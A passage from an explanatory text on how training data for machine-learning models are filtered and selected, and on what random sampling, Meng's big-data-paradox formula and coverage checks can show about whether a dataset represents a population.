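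They also trained on lopsided versions of the whole mixture. When they left out mathematics, code and reasoning, the model scored 27.5 on mathematics, against 57.3 with the final mixture. When they replaced the question-and-answer and instruction data with more mathematics and code, the mathematics score rose to 60.8, but the score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6. The final mixture is a compromise between these versions, and a team with different priorities could reasonably have chosen another.

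The third stage taught the models to handle long documents, raising their limit from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. It used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one. About a third of these tokens came from long documents, mostly academic PDFs. The rest came from the midtraining data, which the team included so that the models would not get worse at short texts.

### What other developers disclose

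Few developers publish this much. Many companies release a model's weights without its training data, and others release neither. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, wanted to reproduce the filters behind well-known models but found some descriptions too vague and others missing, and cited OpenAI's 2023 documentation as an example. The papers on Google's PaLM and Gemini and Meta's LLaMA at least mentioned filters. A year later, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, could not examine the training data of GPT-4o or Llama 3 because they had no access to it. Researchers who study what filters exclude therefore rely on open datasets and on filters rebuilt from published descriptions.

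### Changing only the data

A developer who changes the data and the model at the same time can't tell which one made the difference. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, avoided this problem. They work at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, and trained the same model of 3 billion weights on 200 billion tokens from each of five English web corpora, with identical settings. One of the corpora was Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 data, and another was CuraWeb, their own. They also estimated how educational and informative each corpus was, using a scoring model trained on GPT-4o's judgements, and how evenly it covered 26 topics, using the entropy measure from the previous section:

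| Corpus | Average on ten benchmarks | MMLU (exam questions) | Estimated value of content | Topic entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3% | 28.0% | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| Dolma 3 | 45.3% | 40.6% | 0.46 | 4.09 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.7% | 36.3% | 0.39 | 4.38 |
| DCLM | 46.3% | 39.2% | 0.45 | 4.31 |
| CuraWeb | 48.1% | 47.2% | 0.52 | 4.30 |

The averages are close, but scores on individual benchmarks differ widely. On MMLU, where each question has four possible answers, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu did barely better than guessing, while the one trained on CuraWeb got nearly half the questions right. Each corpus also has its strengths. FineWeb-Edu had the lowest average but the best score on elementary science questions, and CuraWeb came first on only four of the ten benchmarks.

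Li and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, so I put less weight on CuraWeb's first place than on the pattern among the other four. FineWeb-Edu, which contains only pages that a filter rated as educational, has the highest estimated value of content but the lowest average score. It is also the narrowest corpus, with nearly half of its documents in three topics. But breadth doesn't fully explain the scores, since Nemotron-CC is the broadest of the five and scored below DCLM.

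The same team examined the simple rules that most pipelines apply first. One common rule discards a page if its ratio of alphabetic characters is below 0.8, which removes garbled text but also pages full of formulas. The team lowered that threshold to 0.26, relaxed two other rules, dropped five, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. Their version of the stage kept 87.3% of the documents, whereas the standard rules would have kept 32.6%.

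### Handing the choice to software

In 2026, researchers began to automate the search for better data. In Meng and colleagues' system, a language model writes a short program for choosing documents. The system spends about ten minutes training a small model on a sample of the chosen documents, then returns the resulting score to the language model, which writes a new program. Three language models produced 1,200 programs this way. Each program had to choose about 2.6% of ClimbMix, a corpus of 553 million documents that people had already curated.

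The two winning programs both chose many of their documents at random: one took a third this way and the other took half. The program that took a third chose the rest by running tournaments between three documents at a time, with some random noise added to the scores. Documents scored higher if they had a typical length, varied wording and predictable text. Predictability counted for less in repetitive documents, because boilerplate is also easy to predict.

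Plain random choice turned out to be hard to beat. On the largest models tested, with 1.3 billion weights, the results were:

| How the documents were chosen | Bits per byte on held-out ClimbMix text (lower is better) | Score on 22 benchmark tasks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7055 | 0.261 |
| Program found by searching for low bits per byte | 0.7065 | 0.265 |
| Program found by searching for high benchmark scores | 0.7064 | 0.273 |
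| A standard quality filter (DCLM) | 0.7499 | 0.247 |

The held-out text also came from ClimbMix, so the random sample had roughly the same proportions as the test, which helps explain why it did well. On the benchmarks, the best program was ahead by 0.012, about as much as its score varied between training runs. The quality filter did worse than the random sample on both measures, presumably because the corpus had already been curated once, and filtering it again mostly made it less varied.

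Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, go further and choose the text afresh at every step of training. Their system scores a candidate text z by how much training on it should help with a fixed set of target texts:

score(z) = ∇L(target) · P∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on z changes with each weight, and P represents how the training procedure rescales it. A large positive score means that a training step that reduces the loss on z should also reduce the loss on the target texts. In the researchers' tests, this method raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 2.2 percentage points over random selection. They built the target set by searching the training corpus for the documents most similar to benchmark questions.

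### Selection by benchmark score

As that last detail shows explicitly, developers judge a candidate dataset by the benchmark scores of a model trained on it. The other methods do this less directly. Selection therefore optimises capability, as the benchmarks measure it, and not likeness to any population. When choosing the Olmo 3 mixture, the team never compared it with the world's writers or with a sample of the people who would use the model, and they had no reason to if their aim was a capable model.

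The choice of benchmarks shapes the data. When the Olmo team replaced their benchmarks with sets that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the search produced a different data mixture suited to each emphasis. For midtraining, they generated 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with the stated aim of raising the score on it. They report that their emphasis on science and mathematics slightly lowered scores on general knowledge.

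To avoid fooling themselves, the team used 43 benchmark tasks, removed benchmark questions from the midtraining data, and kept four benchmarks aside until release. Some of their measurements used chatbot conversations, which resemble what users will type. These precautions protect against a model that does well only on particular tests, but they don't show whether the data include a group of people whose language appears in none of the tests. If that group's writing were removed from the training data, the scores might not change.

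### African American Language

Deas and colleagues investigated one such group. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, in which a speaker can say "He at home" without "is". Many African Americans use it, though not all, and so do some other people. The researchers ran software over 12 open corpora to estimate which variety of English each document was written in. For the four largest they used samples. These are the shares of documents that the software classified as African American Language:

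| Corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4, before its block list | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| Dolmino (two parts) | 0.02% and 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, at the top, has had relatively little filtering, and FineWeb-Edu, at the bottom, has had some of the strictest. The top figure is uncertain, because the paper's own counts for RedPajama-v2 (684,099 documents in a sample of 176 million) would give 0.39%. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make the most useful comparison because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. Keeping only the educational pages cut the share by a factor of about 30.

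Deas and colleagues conclude that the corpora underrepresent African American Language relative to the US population. That is very likely true, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate because the corpora contain English from all over the world, and people who speak African American Language at home may write differently online.

The software is also poor at detecting African American Language. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out from C4. They found features of African American Language in only 44.7% of the texts to which the software gave a probability of 50–60%, and in only 23.0% of those above 90%, where it should have been most reliable. Many of the false alarms were lists of search terms and names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne. The true shares could therefore be well under half of those in the table, although the software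 will also have missed some genuine texts.

Even among the C4 texts in which the readers did find such features, they thought 51% were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human. Others came from corporate social media accounts, one of which urged people to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents that the software picked out from C4 shared substantial passages with hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of the culture but a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot.

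C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a block list of offensive terms. This removed about 8% of the whole corpus, but 37% of the documents classified as African American Language. Readers found fewer inappropriate texts and stereotypes after the filtering. They still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to generate, though they often disagreed about which ones.

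The researchers then tested 16 newer filters, which use models to judge language, toxicity or quality. They ran the filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents that the software had classified as African American Language and as White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia articles among their examples of good text, the opposite of what I would have guessed.

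The detector's errors weaken this result. The researchers used only documents to which the detector gave a probability of at least 80%, but in C4 the readers had confirmed fewer than a third of the texts in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, much of the first group consisted of lists of search terms, which a good filter should reject. The documents in this group were also about a third shorter on average, which could lower some scores.

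A further test used texts from known sources: transcripts of recorded conversations, tweets and song lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations, which are the closest of the three to everyday speech. The test had no matching set of mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters disadvantage African American Language itself. It does suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because few websites publish transcripts of ordinary conversation.

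### Earlier studies of filters

Concern about whose writing is kept goes back to the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The filter's examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

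Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each difference was modest when the researchers held the others constant. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the measured characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than those about food.

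The researchers also compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored similarly. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction. For essays from an English-language exam, the assigned topic predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used these pages to infer who had made each site and where, and then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. The filters taken from Gopher, a 2021 language model, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law, and 42% of pages from jewellery designers but 16% from counsellors. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% in northern Europe to 31% in eastern Asia. Many of the fashion pages were product lists whose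 main content was in the pictures, so there was some reason for a text filter to remove them. The researchers were more worried about language detectors, which can reject English pages from countries where people mix English with another language.

### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter. Most of a raw web crawl is of little use. In the Olmo 3 data, two-thirds of the pages that had passed the basic rules were exact copies of other pages, and much of the rest of the web is boilerplate, spam or pornography. Even Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable. Training is also expensive. The Olmo team put the cost of training one of their larger models at $2.75 million, and training on junk leaves less of that budget for useful text. Some removals also protect people directly, such as the removal of bank statements.

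An unfiltered crawl would not represent the population either, since a site that automatically generates a million pages has more influence on it than a million people who write nothing online. Including more text from a neglected group does not always help that group. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without people's consent can threaten their privacy, and that bad imitations of their speech can reinforce stereotypes. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Such users need a model that can understand African American Language without imitating it.

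These arguments justify filtering in general, but not any particular threshold. Gururangan and colleagues cite an experiment in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made the resulting model worse at its tasks. Li and colleagues compared filtering by rules alone with their full process, which used looser rules and a model to catch what the rules missed. The full process kept about twice as much text, and the benchmark scores were similar. Removing at least some of the text that standard filters discard therefore seems to bring no benefit, even by the developers' own measure.

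## What can random sampling and a large sample establish?

Filters and data mixtures reflect somebody's judgement about which data are worth having. Statisticians who want a sample to match a population try to replace that judgement with random selection. In a simple random sample of n people, every possible group of n people has the same chance of selection.

Suppose that a share p of the population has some attribute. The share in a random sample will usually differ a little from p, and the typical size of the difference is the standard error:

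standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of random samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the true proportion p, where the standard error for a sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, this margin is at most 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 1 point for 10,000. The size of the population hardly matters. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough however big the pot, provided the cook has stirred it well.

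The formula doesn't depend on what the attribute is. A random sample of 1,000 scans will match a hospital's scans to within about 3 percentage points on the patients' ages, on the make of scanner, and on a mark in the corner of the image that nobody has noticed. Samples chosen by judgement lack this property. Jerzy Neyman examined a hand-picked sample of Italian towns and found it unsatisfactory on the variables its makers had not controlled (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*).

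However, the guarantee applies to one attribute at a time. Among 1,000 attributes, about 50 will fall outside their 95% margins by chance, and margins that hold for all 1,000 at once have to be roughly twice as wide.

### Why training data are rarely a random sample

Drawing a random sample requires a list of the population or a process that gives every member a known chance of selection. Goldman and Tsotsos suggest that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, if they change little from year to year. Using that sample for neighbouring hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar. Nobody has a list of all the scenes that a car's camera will film. Developers of image datasets therefore usually choose categories and fill each one with whatever pictures they can find, a method statisticians call quota sampling.

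Web crawlers collect pages automatically, but not at random. Common Crawl favours websites that are well connected to others. In experiments reported in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages reached roughly half as many top-level domains (such as .de or .gov) when it favoured well-connected sites as when it visited sites in random order.

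Some kinds of website owner are also more likely than others to withdraw their pages from crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what they may visit. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites did so. Crawlers can ignore these files, but one that obeys them will increasingly over-represent misinformation.

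For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. The sample represents the archived pages with enough text to analyse, not the pages that the crawler never reached. It also represents only particular dates. The researchers estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026. Even a perfect random sample from the start of that period would therefore have understated the share by about 13 points by the end.

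### What a large dataset is worth

Developers often hope that a huge dataset will make up for not being random. Meng derived an exact formula for how far it does.

Take a population of N people, and let G be the quantity of interest, say 1 for a person who is vaccinated and 0 for one who isn't. Let R be 1 for the n people in the dataset and 0 for everybody else. The average of R over the whole population is then n/N, the fraction that the dataset includes, which Meng calls f. The mean of G in the dataset is the total of R × G divided by the total of R. Dividing both totals by N turns them into population averages:

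dataset mean = average(RG) / f

Subtracting the true mean gives the error:

error = [average(RG) − f × average(G)] / f

The top line is the covariance of R and G, which is positive if people with high values of G are more likely to be in the dataset. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of G,

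error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded values are correct. The error depends on how strongly inclusion in the data correlates with the value being measured (ρ), how much of the population is missing (f), and how much that value varies across the population (σ).

Now suppose that a dataset has records of one million people from a country of ten million, half of whom have some attribute, and that ρ is 0.01. Then f is 0.1, the square root is 3 and σ is 0.5, so the error is 0.01 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.015. The dataset puts the share at 51.5% instead of 50%. A random sample of m people has a standard error of 0.5/√m, which equals 0.015 when m is about 1,100. The million records are worth about 1,100 random ones. In general,

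equivalent random sample ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible. In this example, it means that the dataset includes 10.3% of the people with the attribute and 9.7% of those without it. Few developers could rule out a difference that small. If the correlation stays the same, collecting more records helps only slowly until the dataset includes most of the population:

| Records, out of ten million people | Actual error | Margin of error from the 1/√n formula | Equivalent random sample |
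|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.0 points | 0.3 points | 100 |
| 1 million | 1.5 points | 0.1 points | 1,100 |
| 5 million | 0.5 points | 0.04 points | 10,000 |
| 9 million | 0.17 points | 0.03 points | 90,000 |

An analyst who treated the million records as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.1 points, a fifteenth of the actual error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Some analysts report an "effective sample size", but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the usual version accounts only for uneven weights, not for selection bias.

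Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping ρ tiny, at around 1/√N, or 0.0003 for a population of ten million. The margin of error therefore doesn't depend on the size of the population. Population size does matter when ρ stays fixed. In a country of 100 million, ten million records with a ρ of 0.01 would be only as informative as a random sample of about 1,100 people.

A big dataset can still be the better choice. Meng compares official records covering 80% of a population with a survey sent to 1% of it, which 60% of those asked answer. The survey is not fully random either, because some people refuse. The official records are more accurate unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey.

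The formula works for any average, including a network's accuracy or loss. Goldman and Tsotsos apply it to test sets by setting G to 1 for each image that the network classifies correctly. If easy images are more likely to be in the test set, ρ is positive and the score is too high. In the tank story, the weather rule classified every photograph in the collection correctly, but only about half of the photographs elsewhere. Training makes this problem worse than it is in a survey, because it selects weights that do well on the recorded examples, whether or not they do well on the rest. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses Meng's formula to explain why adding data can fail to improve a model.

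Goldman and Tsotsos overstate the case when they calculate that, with a correlation of 0.1, a tester would need half of all possible images to get within 5 points of the true accuracy. When a dataset is a tiny fraction of the population, the correlation can't be close to 0.1, so a small test set may well give an accurate score, although its size is no evidence that it does.

### The vaccination surveys of 2021

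In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was collecting counts of the doses, so researchers could check the answers, which is rarely possible with a survey. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, made the comparison:

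| | Axios–Ipsos | Census Household Pulse | Delphi–Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 1,000 per wave | About 75,000 per wave | About 250,000 per week |
| Recruitment | By post, from a list of addresses | By text or email, from households with known contact details | Through Facebook, from its active users |
| Weighting | Age, gender, race, education, income and others | Age, sex, race, education, state and household size | Mainly age, gender and state |
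| Error in mid-May 2021 | 4.2 points | 14 points | 17 points |

Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that by the end of May the largest survey put vaccine uptake at 70%, when the CDC's figure was 53%. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten. A quarter of a million people is about 0.1% of American adults, and the formula shows that at that fraction a correlation of roughly 0.01 is enough to cause this. The CDC's counts may have been slightly wrong, but a 5% error would still put the survey at least 14 percentage points off.

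All three surveys used random selection at some stage. Delphi–Facebook drew randomly from Facebook's active users, and the Census Bureau drew from the households for which it had a phone number or email address, about 81% of the total. Both lists left people out, and many of those invited didn't reply. Axios–Ipsos started from a fuller list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had no internet at home. In one wave, these people made up only 21 of 995 respondents (the text of the paper also gives their share as 1%), and leaving them out raised the estimate of uptake by half a percentage point.

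A small sample does not in itself prevent error. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the true vaccination rate, with a median error of 9.8 points across all 34. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey in India with about 25,000 responses was wrong by 37 points on average, and one with about 2,700 was wrong by 14.

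Election polls have the same weakness. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and answering a large survey in 2016. At that level, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be worth about 400 random ones. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a similar bias in 2024, in a survey of 60,000 people whom the pollsters had matched to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. For estimating Trump's vote share, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth 19 random ones, and the 88 in Wyoming were worth 17. (These figures include people who didn't vote, which probably makes the samples look somewhat worse than they were.)

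### Rare cases and the 3/n rule

Averages are the easy part. A developer may also want to know whether a failure that has never happened in testing is really rare. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n random trials include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 random trials without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Kanal and Randall's team used the same calculation in 1968 to require the 59 targets in a row, since 3/59 is about 5%. One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

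Safety engineers often need much lower rates. Goldman and Tsotsos list some of their targets, from which the rule gives the amount of testing:

| Target | Failure-free random testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10,000 uses (strictest international level for parts in occasional use) | 30,000 uses |
| 1 failure in 10 million flight hours (aircraft) | 30 million hours |
| 1 failure in 100 million driving hours (road vehicles) | 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years |

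The trials also have to be independent. Thirty thousand frames from ten videos are closer to ten trials than to 30,000.

The same arithmetic shows how many examples a developer must collect to include a rare case. If something occurs once in 1,000 cases, 1,000 random draws have a 63% chance of including it at least once, and it takes about 3,000 draws to reach 95%. One example is rarely enough to train or test on, and collecting 100 takes about 100,000 draws on average. More draws do not help if the source excludes the case. For example, photographs taken in German forests will not include a tank in a desert, however many the developer collects.

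A rare case can still cause many failures. If a system handles a million requests a day and is wrong every time a 1-in-1,000 case occurs, it fails 1,000 times a day, always for the same kind of user or situation.

### Stratified sampling and reweighting

Developers who can list the population can make sure their sample includes rare groups. In stratified sampling, they divide the population into groups and draw a random sample from each, and they can sample the small groups more heavily. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six tiers by how well other sites linked to them. The top tier contained only 0.001% of sites, so a simple random sample of 100,000 sites would have included about one of them. The researchers took the whole tier instead, then used the known number of pages of each type to restore the true proportions. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top tier and 27.5%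 in the bottom one.

This method requires a list that shows each member's stratum. If the developer wants overall figures, it also requires the size of each stratum. The right proportions depend on what the data are for. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) advises that data for measuring a system's performance should contain each operating condition as often as it will occur in use. It says training data may include extra examples of difficult or critical situations, such as take-off and landing.

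Quota sampling resembles stratified sampling but lacks the random draw, so it works only if the cases that are easy to get resemble the others in their group. Early studies found that quota samples and random samples gave similar results, but many people had refused to take part in the random ones. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, later studies found bigger differences as response rates rose, which suggests that the two methods had agreed partly because they missed the same people.

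Reweighting can correct the proportions after the data are collected, as it did for the hospital with equal numbers of records from two groups. It worked there because the records within each group were typical of that group. When the data weren't randomly sampled, the developer has to assume that, within each group, whether a person is in the dataset is unrelated to the outcome.

The assumption seems to have failed in one of the vaccination surveys, the Household Pulse. People with no education beyond high school were 39% of American adults but only 14% of respondents in one wave. Weighting corrected the proportions for education and race, yet the survey still overestimated uptake by more than ten percentage points in late May. Vaccinated people were evidently more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same race and education. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political affiliation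 and rural residence played a part, but the survey didn't collect data on affiliation, and its weights didn't distinguish rural from urban areas within a state.

Weights have a cost as well. Meng's formula for a weighted average is

error = ρ′ × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and ρ′ is the correlation between G and the weights, counting everyone outside the dataset as zero. Uneven weights increase the square root, so they help only if they reduce the correlation by more.

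Researchers who know the true answer to a survey question can correct the survey's error on that question. From June 2021, another American survey weighted its responses to match the CDC's count. This removed its error on vaccination by design but did not guarantee that its other results were accurate. Chooi subtracted the bias measured in 2016 from the 2024 poll, and the typical error in Trump's state vote shares fell from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had changed little in eight years, which nobody could have confirmed before the votes were counted. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that images usually have no census to supply the weights.

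### Why the sample alone can't settle it

All these corrections need information from outside the dataset because, as Meng explains, R equals 1 for everybody in the dataset, so it contains no direct information about how R varies with anything. If analysts could calculate ρ from the records alone, they could also calculate the error and remove it without knowing anything about the people left out.

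The million records include 515,000 people with the attribute. The nine million people without records might all have it, or none of them might, so the true share in the whole population could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. The million records would be the same in each case, so any test that uses only those records would give the same result whatever the true share is.

This is why Delseny and colleagues hold that nobody can demonstrate representativeness when the population's distribution is unknown. Partial knowledge of the population can reveal a mismatch, as the census figures on education did for the Household Pulse, but finding none doesn't establish representativeness, because the dataset may still differ from the population on something nobody compared. Bradley and colleagues call representativeness "almost impossible to verify" once a survey has lost it.

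A small random sample of the real cases is often the best evidence available. A group of hospitals could draw 1,000 of last month's scans at random and compare them with its training set, which would reveal most differences of more than a few percentage points in any measured attribute. It could also have doctors label the 1,000 scans and test the network on them. The network's accuracy on the sample would be within about 3 percentage points of its accuracy on all of last month's scans, even if nobody had thought to measure the attribute causing its mistakes.

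## What can a coverage check establish?

Random sampling gathers rare cases slowly, so developers who know which cases matter can instead list them and check that the dataset includes each one.

### Counting subgroups

The simplest check is to count the examples in each subgroup and compare each count with a required minimum. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) cites a rule of thumb from survey research of 20 to 50 people per minor subgroup. These numbers are low, since 30 random test cases measure accuracy only to within about 18 percentage points.

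Researchers ran a coverage check on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating a risk-scoring tool. Each value of sex, age group, race and marital status, taken separately, met the minimum of 10 people. However, these four attributes combine in 2 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 224 ways. An even spread would put about 31 people in each combination, but the dataset had only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times. A model could easily learn from them that all widowed Hispanic people reoffend.

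To measure the effect of such gaps, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict reoffending and tested it on 20 Hispanic women. Its accuracy on them was below 50% when the training data contained no Hispanic women, and rose as the researchers added up to 80, with smaller gains after about 40. These results are rough, because each woman tested accounts for 5 percentage points. The classifier's overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so checking only that figure would have missed the problem. You can find a gap by counting, but you can't tell from the count how much it will matter, because gaps did not harm every group equally. When the researchers removed people of "other races" from the training data, accuracy was 39% for the women in that group and 59% for the men, probably because the men were more like the people who remained.

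### Searching for the gaps

Listing every empty combination is repetitive, because a dataset without snow also has no tanks in snow and no tanks in snow under cloud. Asudeh and colleagues therefore search for the most general gaps, called maximal uncovered patterns. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open. It is uncovered if too few examples match it, and maximal if opening any one of the fixed attributes would make it covered.

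Suppose that the Army took all 200 photographs in the tank story in summer, and that somebody recorded three yes/no attributes for each: tank, cloud and snow. One hundred photographs have a tank and cloud but no snow, and the other 100 have none of the three. Let the minimum be 30. Each attribute can be yes, no or open, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. The search starts with everything open and fixes one more value at each level. When it reaches an uncovered pattern, it reports the gap and skips all the more specific versions, which must be uncovered too:

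| Values fixed | Patterns | Skipped | Counted | Gaps reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Snow |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 | Tank without cloud; cloud without tank |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | None |

The output is three gaps, although 13 of the 27 patterns are uncovered. Asudeh and colleagues also describe a search that starts from the most specific combinations and adds up their counts, which is faster when there are few gaps. A third version follows one line of increasingly specific patterns until it finds a gap, returns to the most general form of that gap, and then skips all more general and more specific versions of it.

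No method of finding gaps is quick in the worst case, because the list of gaps can be very long. By the construction used to prove this, a table with 20 rows and 20 yes/no attributes can have 184,776 maximal gaps. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand when a combination needed at least 50 listings to count as covered. Most of these gaps were combinations of five or six attributes. Someone who knows the subject has to go through such a list and discard the combinations that are impossible or unimportant.

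The tank example differs from their method by including the label, "tank", in the search. Half the photographs were cloudy and half were sunny, so a search over cloud and snow alone would have reported only the missing snow. The search finds the weather shortcut only if the label is one of the columns.

The researchers also calculate which examples to add. Finding the smallest possible set is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so they repeatedly choose the example that fills the most remaining gaps. For the tank data, adding 60 photographs is enough to give every pair of values at least 30 examples. Thirty show tanks in snow under a clear sky, and 30 show empty forest in snow under cloud. But the rule "answer *tank* if there is cloud or snow but not both" still gets all 260 photographs right without detecting tanks, because it depends on a combination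 of three attributes (tank, cloud and snow) and the added photographs were chosen to cover only pairs.

### The arithmetic of combinations

Checking larger combinations would expose that rule, but their number grows quickly. With k yes/no attributes, the number of ways to fix t of them is

C(k, t) × 2ᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes from k. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 760:

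| Attributes fixed, out of 20 | Combinations of values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 760 |
| 3 | 9,120 |
| 4 | 77,520 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

Covering every pair of attribute values takes few examples because each example contains 190 pairs. Eight well-chosen examples can include all 760. But each example contains only one full combination, so covering every full combination 30 times takes more than 31 million examples. Adding ten attributes raises the number of full combinations above a billion.

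Random sampling can require many cases to capture even a pair of conditions, because two unrelated conditions that each occur in 1% of cases appear together in only 1 case in 10,000.

Software testers faced the same arithmetic earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed methods for testing combinations of a program's settings, and *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports its finding that combinations of at most four to six settings are enough to trigger every failure. Testers can therefore stop there. They measure their progress by t-way coverage:

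t-way coverage = (t-way combinations in the test set) / (all valid t-way combinations)

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) applies this measure to training data. NIST's stopping point is harder to justify there, because a network can combine thousands of pixels in one decision, whereas a programmer's instructions usually refer to a few settings at a time. Cody and colleagues also warn that testing each combination once may not be enough, because a combination that triggers a fault in a network does not always trigger it again.

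### Listing the operating conditions

No dataset can cover everything, so engineers have to decide which attributes and combinations of attributes matter. Safety engineers start from the conditions in which the system will be allowed to operate. *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson at the University of York, calls for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate for those conditions. Pictures of German road signs, for example, are not relevant to a car meant for British roads. A set of animal photographs is incomplete if each kind of animal appears only against its own background, however many animals the set contains.

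For a car's camera, a much simplified list might be:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Road | Motorway, city street, country road |
| Surface | Dry, wet, icy |
| Traffic | None, light, heavy |
| Speed | Low, medium, high |

This gives 972 full combinations but only 150 pairs. The engineers would strike out the impossible pairs and require examples of every remaining one. They would then add any larger combinations they had reason to think dangerous, such as fog at night on an icy country road. Records of past accidents would be a good source of these.

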